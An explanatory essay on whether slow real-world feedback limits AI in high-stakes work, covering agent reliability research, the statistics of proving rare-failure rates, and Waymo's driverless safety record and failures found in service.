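# Slow real-world feedback as a limit on AI in high-stakes work

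## What is the claim that slow feedback limits AI?

AI systems often do well in tests of a task long before anyone can trust them to do it unattended. This matters little when mistakes do little harm, since a user can discard a bad answer and ask again. But in driving or medicine a mistake can kill someone, and a system that succeeds nineteen times in twenty may be worse than none. Some researchers hold that developers can make a system dependable in such work only by repeatedly deploying it, observing its failures and improving it. This feedback loop is slow when errors can do serious harm, because few people will accept wide use of a system that still fails. Progress would then depend on the speed of the loop, however fast AI methods improve. Self-driving cars are the standard example.

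The best-known statement of this view is in *AI as Normal Technology*, an essay by Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor of Princeton University that the Knight First Amendment Institute published in April 2025. They argue more broadly that AI will transform the economy over decades, as electricity did, and much of the essay concerns how slowly firms and institutions change. Their narrower claim about feedback concerns how quickly anyone can build an application that works.

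### From methods to applications

Narayanan and Kapoor distinguish four stages that people often lump together as "AI progress". Invention produces new methods, such as large language models. Innovation turns those methods into products and applications. Adoption happens when a person or firm decides to use a product, and diffusion is the wider social process through which use spreads. They argue that fast invention is weak evidence of how fast the later stages will be.

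Narayanan and Kapoor acknowledge a reasonable counterargument. AI methods have become steadily more general, so many applications now take far less work to build. Language models have made a translation program almost trivial to build. AlphaZero, a game-playing program, learned to play chess better than any human from little more than the rules and enough computing power. If this trend continued, a general system could eventually do everything, and nobody would need to develop applications. Narayanan and Kapoor reply that the trend has not held for applications that developers cannot easily simulate and in which errors have serious consequences.

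Their evidence is a comparison between AlphaZero and self-driving cars. AlphaZero played against itself and learned from the results, which produced better games to learn from, and it needed only a few hours. Self-driving cars went through a similar loop over more than two decades: better technology let the cars drive in more realistic conditions, the driving yielded better data, and the data improved the technology. They attribute the difference to safety, which limited how much larger each round of driving could be than the one before. AlphaZero could lose games without hurting anyone, but a company that wants to drive ten times as many miles has to be fairly sure that it won't cause ten times as many deaths.

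The argument also depends on the premise that better methods do not greatly reduce the amount of experience a system needs. Most of the serious disagreement is about that premise.

### Reliability and compounding errors

Capability is whether a system can do a task at all, while reliability is how consistently it does the task correctly under the conditions it meets in use. Engineers count reliability in nines. 99% is two nines, 99.9% is three, and each further nine cuts failures tenfold. The capability-reliability gap is the difference between what a system can do at its best and what it does dependably. Narayanan and Kapoor consider this gap a major barrier to useful AI agents, which are systems that carry out tasks such as booking travel.

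An accuracy score does not show how consistently an agent succeeds at each task. In *What will be left for us to work on?*, a keynote to a machine-learning conference in Seoul, Narayanan (2026) described two ways an agent could score 70%. It could solve the same 70% of tasks on every attempt, in which case a firm can hand it those tasks and keep the rest. Or it could have a 30% chance of failing at any task, in which case the firm can't safely hand it any. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) measures this difference by running each task several times, computing (2p − 1)², where p is the share of runs that succeed, and averaging over tasks. A task that the agent always solves or always fails scores 1, and a task that it solves half the time scores 0. Narayanan's predictable agent would score 1 and the erratic one 0.16.

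Rabanser and colleagues tested 15 models, released by OpenAI, Google and Anthropic between early 2024 and mid-2026, on web research and simulated airline customer service. The researchers repeated each task five times, reworded the instructions, and deliberately made the agents' tools fail. Accuracy rose steeply over that period, but Narayanan says overall reliability rose only five or ten percentage points. Newer models judged their own chances better and broke fewer rules, but they still solved a task on one run and failed it on the next.

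This is good evidence that AI systems do not automatically become reliable as they become more capable. It is weaker evidence that slow feedback limits AI, because the researchers found these failures with little effort in a laboratory, and developers can train against failures they can reproduce there.

Small error rates matter because they compound over long tasks. If an agent gets each of n steps right with probability p, errors are independent, and any error ruins the task, the chance of success is pⁿ. At 99% per step, the agent completes a 100-step task about 37% of the time.

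| Success per step | 10 steps | 100 steps | 1,000 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | 90% | 37% | 0.004% |
| 99.9% | 99% | 90% | 37% |
| 99.99% | 99.9% | 99% | 90% |

Each extra nine buys a task ten times as long at the same odds.

Real agents depart from this formula, partly because they can notice and repair some of their errors. In *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, Ord (2025) found that data on a set of research-engineering tasks fitted a constant failure rate for each minute a human would need to do the work. Each agent would then have a half-life, the task length at which it succeeds half the time. In a February 2026 note, *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On*, Ord instead accepted an analysis by Gus Hamilton in which the failure rate falls as a task proceeds.

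The correction raises the expected success rate on very long tasks but shortens the tasks that agents can complete with high reliability. If an agent succeeds half the time on ten-hour tasks, a constant failure rate implies that it succeeds 99% of the time on tasks of about nine minutes. With the decline that Hamilton estimated, that length falls to about half a minute. Another curve, which fits the data slightly better, gives a length twenty times Hamilton's, and Ord concludes that the task length at which agents reach 99% reliability is deeply uncertain.

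### Learning, proof and consent

"Slow feedback" covers three obstacles that Narayanan and Kapoor treat more or less as one.

The learning limit is that some failures appear only in use, so developers cannot correct them beforehand. Narayanan and Kapoor mention the early Bing chatbot, which behaved erratically in long conversations that its developers evidently had not expected, and a hospital tool for predicting sepsis that performed far worse in hospital use than in validation. It would count against this limit if a system with almost no experience of some high-stakes setting failed there as rarely as systems with years of use, or if field records showed that testers had already produced nearly every serious failure in simulation.

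Proving that a system is reliable is a separate problem from making it reliable. A car may already be safer than a human driver, but serious crashes are so rare that its maker cannot show this without a great many miles of driving. Better training does little to change that. Evidence against this limit on proof would be a working substitute for real-world use. If simulated tests or mathematical verification predicted the failure rates of several new systems, and later use confirmed the predictions, regulators would have good reason to accept such evidence for the next one.

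Consent is another limit, because people and regulators restrict the real-world use of AI systems, sometimes regardless of the evidence. *Why We Demand Perfect Machines Yet Tolerate Human Carnage* (Slotkin, 2026) argues that drivers' illusion of being better than average is slowing the adoption of self-driving vehicles that could save tens of thousands of lives a year. Consent would not be a separate limit if permission and public acceptance regularly followed soon after good safety data. And if companies deployed freely in places with lax rules but their systems became reliable no sooner, restrictions could not have been the cause of the delay.

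These obstacles make one another worse, since restricting a system's use also slows learning and proof, but they need different remedies. A perfect simulator would remove most of the limit on learning but might not persuade regulators. If a government waived every permit, it would still need time to find out how often the system kills people.

### How fast exposure can grow

A simple model helps to show where the time goes. It is an illustration, and its numbers come from no particular industry. Suppose that a developer begins with exposure E0 (miles driven per year, say, or patients treated), and that the work requires exposure E1. At the end of each cycle, of length T, the developer reviews the failures and lets exposure grow by a factor g. After n cycles exposure stands at E0 × gⁿ, so the time needed to reach E1 is

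T × ln(E1/E0) / ln(g)

With one-year cycles, a thousandfold rise takes about ten years at g = 2, about 6.3 years at g = 3, and 3 years at g = 10. AlphaZero's cycles were very short, and only computing power limited its growth.

The wait is proportional to T, so halving the review period halves the wait. It grows only with the logarithm of the target, so a millionfold rise takes just twice as long as a thousandfold one. A method that learns as much from a tenth of the experience lowers E1 tenfold and saves 2.1 cycles at g = 3. Improvements in AI can therefore reduce the learning limit by a couple of years at a time, and enough of them would eliminate it. They help much less where E1 is the exposure needed for proof, because statistics largely determines that number.

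The model's assumption of steady growth favours the developer. A bad accident can push g below one or end the programme, and Narayanan and Kapoor think the robotaxi company Cruise fell behind its rival Waymo in large part because it lost its licence. The model also gives a reason to doubt their main example. Twenty yearly cycles at g = 3 would multiply exposure about 3.5 billion times, but actual growth was nowhere near that. Perhaps growth was far slower for long stretches. It seems at least as likely that the early cars were not good enough to be worth scaling up, in which case part of the two decades was due to immature methods rather than a safety cap.

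### Tacit knowledge and experiments on people

Narayanan and Kapoor give two further reasons. The one about tacit knowledge applies even where nobody could get hurt. Much of what an organisation knows exists only in the habits of its staff, so a model cannot learn it by reading. The feedback loop may then have to run separately in each sector, or even in each organisation, and privacy concerns keep one firm's lessons from reaching another. In *AI as Normal Technology*, a set of slides on the essay, Narayanan summarised the point as "Learning from the internet is over."

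In *AI is not a normal technology*, the blogger theahura (2026) answers that developers could pay enough people to let themselves be recorded at work, then train the next model on the recordings. This would probably capture a good deal of unwritten routine, and it would cost money but not take decades. It would capture less of what happens after a machine makes a mistake that no experienced employee would make.

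The remaining reason is the burden that experiments place on society. Where AI has to go beyond what people already know, such as in drug testing or economic policy, somebody must try things out on people or organisations. Narayanan and Kapoor expect that societies probably will not let such experiments increase rapidly for the sake of AI development, and say that they should not. So this limit is partly a choice they recommend, and a society could choose otherwise.

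### Later versions and the main objection

Narayanan and Kapoor have since restated the claim more than once. In *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* (2025), they emphasized a causal framework in which benefits and risks arise when people deploy AI, and many limits on its power lie outside the systems themselves. They called this a very weak claim, one that strikes many readers as almost tautological. In his July 2026 keynote, Narayanan defended the framework as correct "unless and until" there is some discontinuity, for example through recursive self-improvement, in which AI builds better AI. He also offered a rule of thumb that an agent can, for now, combine only two of three properties: being general-purpose, working in high-stakes settings and running without a human.

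In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (November 2026) treat the limits as something to reform. They criticise resistance to self-driving cars that are safer than human drivers, and ask whether drug testing could become faster, perhaps with more of it done on computers. In 2025 the social limit had appeared mainly as a restraint worth keeping. The two positions are compatible, since one can oppose both reckless experiments and the obstruction of proven systems, but in the later one they concede that some of the delay does no good.

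The main general objection is that AI, unlike electricity, may be able to get round these limits by itself. Steve Newman's *Lab vs. Life*, which explains the 2025 essay, gives several versions of this objection. An AI that became a superhuman programmer in the laboratory might acquire general skills that let it master other work with little feedback. AI might adapt itself to a job, whereas jobs had to adapt to earlier technologies. Bold early adopters might outcompete cautious ones. *AI is Not Normal Technology*, a 2026 critique, accepts both the capability-reliability gap and slow adoption in safety-critical work, but objects that slow adoption is evidence only about institutions, not about the technology they are adopting.

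Narayanan and Kapoor replied to the blogger Scott Alexander in their 2025 guide that self-improvement cannot remove bottlenecks that lie outside the AI. In the keynote, Narayanan gave the example of clinical trials, which often need thousands of people and 10 to 15 years, and which no computation in a laboratory replaces. In a footnote to the guide, they acknowledge that their whole thesis might be wrong, and that this is more likely if AI achieves recursive self-improvement.

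The reply is strong on proof, which depends on counts of miles or patients, and on consent, which depends on other people's decisions, but it is weaker on learning. How much practice a system needs to do a job well depends on its design, which better methods can change. People learn to drive with far less practice than any self-driving car has had. Narayanan has debated with the AI forecaster Ajeya Cotra whether AI progress has a speed limit. For learning, the answer depends on how far skill gained in one kind of work carries over to another.

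## How much experience does it take to show that a rare failure is rare?

The limit on proof is easier to quantify than the limits on learning and consent. Human drivers cause few deaths per mile. In 2013, Americans drove nearly 3 trillion miles and 32,719 people died in crashes, or 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles.

### A record with no failures

Suppose that a car has the same small chance F of a fatal failure in every mile, and that one mile has no effect on the next. Its reliability per mile is R = 1 − F, and its chance of driving n miles without a failure is Rⁿ. A tester who wants confidence C that the failure rate is below F needs a clean run so long that a car with rate F would have had only a 1 − C chance of completing it. So Rⁿ = 1 − C, which gives

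n = ln(1 − C) / ln(R)

When F is small, ln(R) is almost exactly −F, and ln(0.05) is about −3. At 95% confidence the formula therefore reduces to n ≈ 3/F, which is known as the rule of three. To show that a failure happens less than once in a million miles, a car has to drive about three million miles without one, and showing a rate ten times lower takes ten times as many miles.

In the RAND Corporation report *Driving to Safety*, Kalra and Paddock (2016) applied this formula to the rate of deaths from human driving and found that cars would have to drive 275 million miles without a death. A fleet of 100 cars driving day and night at 25 miles per hour would need about 12.5 years. Finishing without a death would mean only that cars exactly as dangerous as human drivers would have had a one-in-twenty chance of doing the same, not that the fleet is safer with 95% probability.

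### Fleets that sometimes fail

Any large fleet will eventually be in a fatal crash, so a realistic test has to allow for some deaths. Kalra and Paddock first asked how far a fleet must drive before anyone can estimate its death rate to within 20%. If x deaths occur, chance moves the count by roughly √x, and the relative error at 95% confidence is 1.96/√x. Reducing that error to 0.2 takes 96 deaths, which a fleet with the human death rate would reach after 8.8 billion miles.

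They then asked how far a fleet must drive to show that it beats people. If H is the human death rate and the fleet's true rate is lower by a fraction A, their formula can be rearranged as

n = (1 − A)/A² × (z₁ + z₂)² / H

Here z₁ is 1.645 for 95% confidence, and z₂ sets the power, meaning the chance that a fleet which really is better will pass. For a fleet 20% safer than people, 5 billion miles give a power of only 50%, so a deserving fleet would fail half the time. Raising the power to 80% takes 11 billion miles, or about 500 years for the 100 cars. Injuries and crashes are much more common than deaths, and the mileages fall in proportion:

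| What the fleet must show | Deaths (1.09 per 100 million miles) | Reported injuries (77) | Reported crashes (190) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rate no higher than people's, with no failures | 275 million miles | 3.9 million | 1.6 million |
| Its own rate to within 20% | 8.8 billion | 125 million | 51 million |
| A 20% improvement on people, with 80% power | 11 billion | 161 million | 65 million |

### What if the cars are much safer?

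The 20% was only an example, but the last row depends heavily on it because the formula divides by A². The requirement rises to 215 billion miles if the cars are just 5% safer than people, while the formula gives 177 million miles if they are 80% safer.

That last figure cannot be right, because it is lower than the 275 million miles that a fleet needs even with no deaths. The formula relies on a normal approximation, which treats the distribution of deaths as a symmetrical bell curve, and Kalra and Paddock say that this requires more than about 30 expected failures. Over 177 million miles, a fleet 80% safer than human drivers would average 0.4 deaths. A fleet no safer than human drivers would average 1.9 and have a 14% chance of none, so even a record of no deaths over that distance would not show with 95% confidence that a fleet is safer.

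With so few events, one has to use the Poisson distribution directly. If a fleet expects m deaths, its chance of having at most two is

e^(−m) × (1 + m + m²/2)

The chance of two or fewer deaths falls to 5% when the expected number, m, is 6.30. At the human rate, 6.30 deaths correspond to 578 million miles. A fleet 80% safer than people would expect 1.26 deaths over the same distance and would have an 87% chance of two or fewer. So a test that allows up to two deaths in about 580 million miles has 95% confidence and, for such a fleet, 87% power. A test that allows no deaths needs only 275 million miles, but the same fleet would fail it 45% of the time. In *Planning Reliability Assurance Tests for Autonomous Vehicles*, Zheng, Lu and colleagues (2023) treat this as a trade-off between consumer's risk, the chance that a bad product passes, and producer's risk, the chance that a good one fails.

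The same calculation for other improvements, choosing in each case the shortest test with at least 80% power, gives:

| True improvement on people | Normal formula, 80% power | Exact test | Deaths allowed | Power of exact test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 11.3 billion miles | 12.9 billion miles | 121 | 80% |
| 50% | 1.1 billion | 1.8 billion | 12 | 82% |
| 80% | 177 million | 578 million | 2 | 87% |
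| 90% | 70 million | 435 million | 1 | 92% |

The often-repeated claim that proof takes billions of miles is therefore true only of cars that are slightly better than people. Cars that are far better still need hundreds of millions. Waymo had driven 271 million driverless miles by June 2026, but it does not report deaths as a separate category because it has too few miles for a statistically significant result. The test is also valid only if the company fixes the distance in advance. A company that checks the figures every month and stops when they look good will pass bad cars more than 5% of the time.

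### Can injuries stand in for deaths?

Waymo estimates that human drivers in the places where it operates have 3.77 injury crashes per million miles, and 0.21 crashes with a serious injury or a death. The two-failure test would take about 1.7 million miles for injuries and 30 million for serious injuries, compared with 578 million for deaths. The Argument's *We absolutely do know that Waymos are safer than human drivers*, a January 2026 reply to a sceptical Bloomberg article, defends judging the cars by these more frequent crashes. When an outcome is extremely rare, researchers normally study a more common one instead.

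Whether fewer injury crashes mean fewer deaths depends on how deadly the remaining crashes are. Deaths per mile equal injury crashes per mile multiplied by deaths per injury crash. If injury crashes fall by 80%, deaths also fall unless the average injury crash becomes at least five times as deadly. Bishop (2016) gave a reason to expect no such change in *How Many Miles of Driving Would It Take*, a post to a system safety mailing list. Driverless cars still have the seat belts and airbags that keep many crashes from becoming fatal.

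But the mix of crashes does change. *Where ADS Crashes Differ* (2026) points out that a type of crash whose rate falls by more than the total makes up a smaller share of the crashes that remain. Waymo reports 96% fewer injury crashes between vehicles at intersections but only 48% fewer front-to-rear ones. If the remaining crashes were mostly the deadly kind, the drop in injuries would overstate the drop in deaths. For a car with 20% fewer injury crashes, a 25% rise in deaths per injury crash would cancel the benefit, whereas for a car with 80% fewer, it would take an implausible fivefold rise. Large improvements are therefore easier to prove with injury data and also safer to extrapolate to deaths.

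Serious injuries are a closer substitute for deaths than injuries of any kind. Waymo counts deaths and serious injuries together, because otherwise a technology that turned serious injuries into deaths would appear to be an improvement. But counts of ordinary injuries don't cover failures that haven't happened yet, such as a cyberattack that makes thousands of cars crash on one day. The independence assumption also fails in such a case, because every car in a fleet may run the same software.

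More common events are also harder to count consistently. For *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026), researchers at the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS) reviewed 736 crashes of automated vehicles on public roads and judged only 22% serious enough that a person would probably have reported them to the police. Among human drivers, about half of all crashes and a third of injury crashes go unreported. Comparing all automated-vehicle crashes with only the reported human ones would therefore make the automated vehicles look far worse than they are.

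Comparisons of fatality rates can also go wrong when they mix units. If two cars each drive 100,000 miles and then collide, killing one person, there is one death per 200,000 miles but one vehicle in a fatal crash per 100,000 miles. The Argument found that Bloomberg's writer had used deaths per mile for human drivers and vehicles in fatal crashes per mile for Waymo.

The human benchmark changes over time. Kalra and Paddock noted that the American traffic death rate had fallen to 1.09 per 100 million miles, from 1.73 in 1994. Random error in the benchmark is small because people drive so much. The harder problem is deciding which people, roads and conditions to compare the cars with, and companies have an incentive to choose a flattering comparison.

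### Why rare failures are so numerous

The discussion so far has assumed a constant failure rate. Developers want to lower it, and the long tail of rare faults makes this progressively harder. A car might have ten common faults, each of which causes a failure once in 100,000 miles, and 10,000 rare ones, each of which causes a failure once in a billion miles. Together the common faults cause a failure every 10,000 miles. They all show up quickly, and fixing them cuts the failure rate elevenfold. The rare faults together still cause a failure every 100,000 miles, but fixing any one of them removes only a ten-thousandth of the remaining failures. A fleet of these cars would have to drive almost 700 million miles before half of the rare faults had appeared at least once.

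In *On the Need for a Statistical Foundation in Scenario-Based Testing*, Zhao, Aghazadeh-Chakherlou and colleagues (2025) cite a study of large, old IBM software systems in which over 60% of the faults were "5,000-year bugs", each of which would cause a failure about once in 5,000 years of operation. They warn that testers who look for strange driving situations may therefore fix many faults but barely improve safety, while ordinary driving tends to reveal the faults that matter most in use.

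A developer can estimate how much of the tail is still unseen by using the Good-Turing estimate, which grew out of Alan Turing's wartime codebreaking and which I. J. Good published in 1953. It puts the chance that the next event will be of a new kind at N₁/N, where N is the number of events so far and N₁ is the number of kinds that have occurred exactly once. The reasoning is that if you remove one event at random from the record, the chance that no other event in the record is of its kind is N₁/N.

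Suppose the imaginary car, with its common faults gone, drives 100 million miles while its developer logs its failures without fixing them. The log would contain about 1,000 failures, about 905 of them the only one of their kind. The probability that the next failure would be of a new kind would then be roughly 90%. This estimate assumes that future driving resembles past driving, so it would not apply in a new city. It also depends on how finely failures are sorted into kinds, and it does not measure how dangerous the new ones will be.

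### Extrapolating from past improvement

Reliability growth models forecast the failure rate of a system that engineers keep repairing. In the Crow-AMSAA model, which the American military developed, the failure rate after t miles is

λ(t) = a × t^(−b)

where a reflects how bad the system was at the start and b how fast it improves. The model assumes that engineers respond to failures with fixes, that conditions stay much the same, and that every tenfold increase in exposure cuts the rate by the same factor. At b = 0.5, another nine takes 100 times the total exposure so far. At b = 0.3 it takes more than 2,000 times.

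Small differences in b therefore produce very different forecasts. In *A Comprehensive Mathematical and System-Level Analysis of Autonomous Vehicle Timelines*, Perrone (2024), who runs a robotics company, works through an example with a target of one death per 100 million miles. Reaching that target takes 4 trillion miles at b = 0.5 and about 10²¹ miles at b = 0.3. Perrone offers these numbers as illustrations, and they don't fit the record. With b = 0.5, his figures imply more than 600 deaths in a fleet's first 271 million miles, but Waymo has had only a handful of crashes that caused a serious injury or worse over that distance without a driver.

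Such models do better on common events. In *Assessing the Safety and Reliability of Autonomous Vehicles from Road Testing*, Zhao, Robu and colleagues (2019) fitted eight of them to 528 disengagements, when a human driver took over from a Waymo car, during 51 months of tests. The forecasts differed at first, some too optimistic and others too pessimistic. After the researchers corrected each model for its past errors, most forecast that the car would typically go another 7,000 to 8,000 miles before the next disengagement. They consider this useful for planning tests but not for deciding whether a car is safe. That decision requires a forecast for the car after its latest change, which may have broken the trend. If the change made serious failures more frequent, the model's forecast would stay the same until the next failure occurred.

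### Starting from other evidence

Before a car is tested on the road, its makers have tested the parts, run simulations and examined the design. Bayesian statistics can include this evidence through a prior, a probability distribution for the failure rate before road testing begins. *Closed-Loop Policies for Operational Tests of Safety-Critical Systems* (Morton, Wheeler and Kochenderfer, 2017) uses a gamma distribution with parameters α and β, which act like α failures in β miles of imaginary driving. After k failures in n real miles, the parameters become α + k and β + n. If α is 1 and β is 100 million miles, the car needs only 175 million real miles without a death to reach the RAND standard.

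The same mathematics shows that, with almost no prior evidence, a system that has run for n miles without a failure has only about an even chance of running another n miles without one. Bev Littlewood and Lorenzo Strigini pointed this out for safety-critical software in 1993. Road testing alone therefore cannot justify confidence far beyond the distance tested.

The weakness of the Bayesian approach is that someone must choose the prior, and when failures are few the choice largely decides the answer. Zhao, Strigini and their co-authors dealt with this in the 2019 paper by asking for less. An assessor states only a confidence θ that the car already meets some ambitious target ε, and the method then finds the most pessimistic prior consistent with that statement. With no deaths, the distance needed for 95% confidence that the car is at least as safe as people works out as

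n = ln(19 × (1 − θ)/θ) / (H − ε)

If the target is a vehicle 100 times safer than human drivers, an assessor who is 90% confident beforehand that the vehicle meets it needs 69 million miles without a death, a quarter of RAND's figure. An assessor who is 10% confident needs 476 million. The two methods require the same mileage when prior confidence is about 50%, so prior evidence reduces the driving needed only if it makes the vehicle more likely than not to meet the target.

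Under the same assumptions, a single death raises the confident assessor's requirement from 69 million miles to about 1.6 billion, because a death is very surprising if the car is as safe as the assessor supposed. The exact classical test needs 435 million miles when one death is allowed. Part of the 1.6 billion arises because the method is extremely conservative. It also needs a limit on how safe any car could be, which Zhao and colleagues set at one death per 10¹⁵ miles, and a less extreme limit would reduce the total considerably.

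The Bayesian reply shows that the 275-million-mile requirement is not fixed, but most of the confidence in a car's safety must then come from the prior. Zhao and colleagues suggest that a simple safety system, separate from the machine learning and verifiable by conventional methods, could justify part of that confidence. They concede that nobody had yet found a way to justify enough of it for the safety levels people want from self-driving cars.

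### Does new software reset the count?

All these calculations treat the fleet as a single unchanging system, but developers constantly update their software. Jackson, Richmond and colleagues (2021), in *Certified Control*, hold that any change to the code invalidates the statistical evidence from earlier miles. Koopman (2025), in *Autonomous Vehicle Safety*, makes the weaker claim that each update, which may come weekly, could invalidate past experience, as could changes in the surroundings. If every update did invalidate the earlier evidence, a company would have to drive 275 million miles without a death between updates, which would make statistical proof impossible for any car that is regularly updated.

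Waymo pools the miles from all its software releases because splitting them would leave too little data for statistically significant results, and because the fleet has grown so quickly that recent miles make up most of the total. Pooling is a fair way to measure the service's effect on road safety so far, but it gives weaker evidence about future software. For that, Waymo relies on separate checks of each release and on a safety case, a structured argument that the car is safe enough to deploy.

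After a software update, it seems right to count past miles as evidence to the extent that whatever prevented accidents is still in place. Engineers can design systems to keep it in place. Jackson and colleagues propose a small monitor that blocks any action unless the main software supplies sensor evidence that the action is safe. Developers could then retrain the main software without changing the monitor or losing confidence in it. The researchers tried the idea on a model-scale obstacle-detection problem, which is far short of everything a car must do in traffic.

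A large fleet can also test each release after deploying it. Waymo's cars drive millions of miles a week, and the two-failure test for injuries takes 1.7 million miles, so a week can be enough to show that a new release still injures people less often than human drivers do. Showing that it is no worse than the previous release takes longer. If Waymo's current rate of 0.67 injury crashes per million miles doubled, the change would probably become apparent within about 15 million miles. Detecting a 20% rise would take roughly 250 million miles, and the company would have replaced the software many times by then.

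## What does the record of self-driving cars show?

Between 2004 and 2007 DARPA, the US military's research agency, held three races for driverless vehicles. In the first, no vehicle got further than about seven miles along a course of roughly 140 miles across the Mojave Desert. The next year five vehicles finished a similar course, and in 2007 six completed a course through mock city streets with other traffic. Google hired several of the engineers and in 2009 began its own project, which became the company Waymo in 2016.

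Success in the races made the remaining work look small. In 2012 Sergey Brin, Google's co-founder, said that ordinary people would have access to self-driving cars within five years. Ford promised in 2016 to put cars without steering wheels into service by 2021, and General Motors planned to launch a robotaxi service in big cities in 2019. None of this happened on time. Waymo gave a blind man a ride alone through Austin in 2015, but according to IIHS it didn't open a driverless service to the public until 2020, in Phoenix. It added San Francisco in 2022, Los Angeles in 2023 and a small operation in Austin in 2024.

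For its first three years the service was tiny:

| Period | Waymo's driverless miles |
|---|---|
| 2020 | 0.07 million |
| 2021 | 0.33 million |
| 2022 | 0.52 million |
| 2023 | 9.1 million |
| 2024 | 40 million |
| January 2025 to March 2026 | about 170 million |
| April to June 2026 | about 50 million |

Waymo drove about as far in the second quarter of 2026 as in its whole driverless history up to the end of 2024. It reported 50,000 paid rides a week in May 2024, and in September 2026 it provided about 357,000 a week in California alone, according to Hubbard (2026), in *Waymo's California Rides Hit A Record, But Empty Miles Are Piling Up*. By November it served 15 metropolitan areas with about 4,500 vehicles. Dimauro (2026), in *Waymo plans to quintuple its fleet*, reported a target of 20,000 vehicles by the end of 2027.

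Growth has slowed. Annual mileage rose seventeenfold in 2023 and more than fourfold in 2024, but the pace in mid-2026 implies that it has since grown about 2.4-fold a year. California's September rides were only about 8% above the peak in April.

### Waymo's own figures

Waymo reports that through June 2026 its cars had 0.01 crashes with a serious injury or death per million miles, compared with 0.21 for human drivers in the same places. Over 271.3 million miles, Waymo's cars had about three such crashes, while human drivers would have had about 58 at their rate. Three events are too few for a precise estimate, but even 8.8 crashes, the upper end of the 95% confidence interval, would be 85% below the human figure.

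Waymo counts its crashes from reports that federal regulators require, including crashes that were another driver's fault. The benchmark for human drivers comes from police crash records and estimates of miles driven in the counties where Waymo operates. Waymo limits the benchmark to passenger vehicles on surface streets and weights each part of a city by how much its own cars drive there, because dense districts have more crashes per mile. It also raises the human injury rate to allow for unreported crashes. It doesn't adjust the human rates of serious injuries or airbag deployments in this way, which probably favours the human drivers.

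Without the correction for unreported crashes, the human injury rate would fall from 3.77 to about 2.6 per million miles, and Waymo's rate of 0.67 would still be 74% lower.

Waymo leaves freeways out of the comparison because it has driven too little on them, so its safety figures do not cover the roads where it has had some of its worst trouble in 2026.

### The insurers' study

IIHS, which American car insurers fund, used a different method. Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger (2026), in *Rise of the machines*, compared about 50 million driverless Waymo miles from 2021 to 2024 with 222 billion miles by human drivers, again without freeways. They left out robotaxi crashes that a person would probably not have reported to the police, rather than scaling up the human figures, and kept doubtful cases in the count. This left 64 Waymo crashes, or 1.28 per million miles, compared with 4.06 for human drivers.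 Waymo's rate was 68% lower, with a 95% confidence interval of 60% to 75%.

| City | Waymo miles | Waymo crashes | Waymo rate per million miles | Human rate | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phoenix | 28.2 million | 31 | 1.10 | 4.63 | −76% |
| San Francisco | 16.0 million | 25 | 1.56 | 2.40 | −35% |
| Los Angeles | 5.2 million | 6 | 1.16 | 4.01 | −71% |
| Austin | 0.6 million | 2 | 3.60 | 3.48 | +4% |

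The Austin figure is based on only two crashes, so the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from an eighth of the human rate to almost four times it. Waymo has since driven 21 million miles in Austin and reports 84% fewer injury crashes there than its benchmark.

The result for San Francisco depends heavily on the benchmark. Teoh and colleagues used the whole urban area, including Oakland, and found about 1.3 human injury crashes per million miles, while Waymo's benchmark for the city is 6.71. The correction for unreported crashes accounts for a factor of about 1.5, and most of the remaining factor of 3.6 probably comes from the greater danger of the dense streets where Waymo's cars spend their time. If so, the IIHS comparison understates Waymo's advantage in San Francisco. Waymo's own comparison, however, depends on a model of local risk. Waymo has far fewer injury crashes by either method,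 about 75% fewer with the IIHS benchmark and 90% fewer with Waymo's.

Much less is known about deaths. Waymo does not report them separately, and Teoh and colleagues found no fatal robotaxi crashes in the federal reports for 2021 to 2024. News reports have since described at least two fatal crashes involving driverless Waymo cars. In January 2025 a speeding driver in San Francisco hit a line of stopped vehicles, including an empty Waymo, and killed a person in another car. That September a motorcyclist in Tempe, Arizona, ran into the back of a Waymo that was yielding to a pedestrian, and another vehicle then struck and killed the rider.

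The human drivers in the IIHS data were involved in fatal crashes 4,895 times. At their rate per mile, Waymo's 271 million miles would have produced about six involvements. If Waymo's full count were two, a fleet as dangerous as those drivers would have two or fewer about 6% of the time. That would suggest Waymo is safer, but it would fall short of the usual 5% standard for statistical significance, even before allowing for differences between the roads.

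### Objections to the comparison

Waymo has an interest in the result. Anyone can download its crash data and repeat the analysis, and the IIHS researchers reached a similar conclusion by their own method, but both checks rely on mileage data that Waymo supplies. Other robotaxi companies publish little or no mileage data, so outsiders can't calculate their crash rates.

The average for human drivers includes people who are drunk, tired or distracted, and people in old cars. Teoh and colleagues warn that beating this average does not make a car "safe". Waymo replies that its cars replace that average mix of drivers. It also cites a study, done with the reinsurer Swiss Re, that set a stricter standard by comparing Waymo with human drivers in cars from the 2018 to 2021 model years. Over 25 million miles, Waymo had 90% fewer bodily injury insurance claims than those drivers.

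Robotaxis also travel empty much of the time, so fewer people can be hurt in a crash. Almost half of the Waymo vehicles in the IIHS crashes had no occupants. This must explain part of the fall in injuries, but probably not most of it, because crashes without any injury were also 63% less frequent than among human drivers. Waymo also reports the same 82% reduction for airbag deployments as for injuries.

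The help that Waymo's cars get from people makes it even harder to judge the reliability of the AI itself. When a car is unsure, it can stop and ask a remote worker for information. Hubbard reports 161,824 such stops in California in the third quarter of 2026, about one every 200 miles, the same rate as in the previous quarter. Waymo says that the remote workers advise the cars and do not drive them. Even so, the crash figures are for cars with human support. Without it, the software would have stopped being useful, and perhaps safe, many times a day.

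### Failures that appeared in service

Some failures barely affect crash statistics because nobody got hurt, either by luck or because other people reacted. Several such failures in Waymo's cars became known only after the company had opened its service to the public.

In September 2025 a video from Atlanta showed a Waymo driving around a school bus that had stopped to let children off. Cameras on school buses in Austin recorded about twenty more illegal passes that autumn. Waymo updated its software in November and issued a recall in December, but the first fix did not stop the violations, which the Austin school district was still reporting in January 2026, four months after the video.

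The power cut in San Francisco on 20 December 2025 exposed a different weakness, one that appears only when many cars in a large fleet meet the same problem at once. Waymo's cars treat a dark traffic light as a four-way stop, and they passed thousands of dark lights that day. Sometimes, though, a car sends a request for a remote worker to confirm that it may go. About a third of the city had lost power, and so many cars sent requests at once that a backlog formed and some cars stood blocking junctions. A test of one car at one dark light could not have revealed this problem. Waymo suspended its service, resumed it the next day and within days announced an update that would give the cars information about outages.

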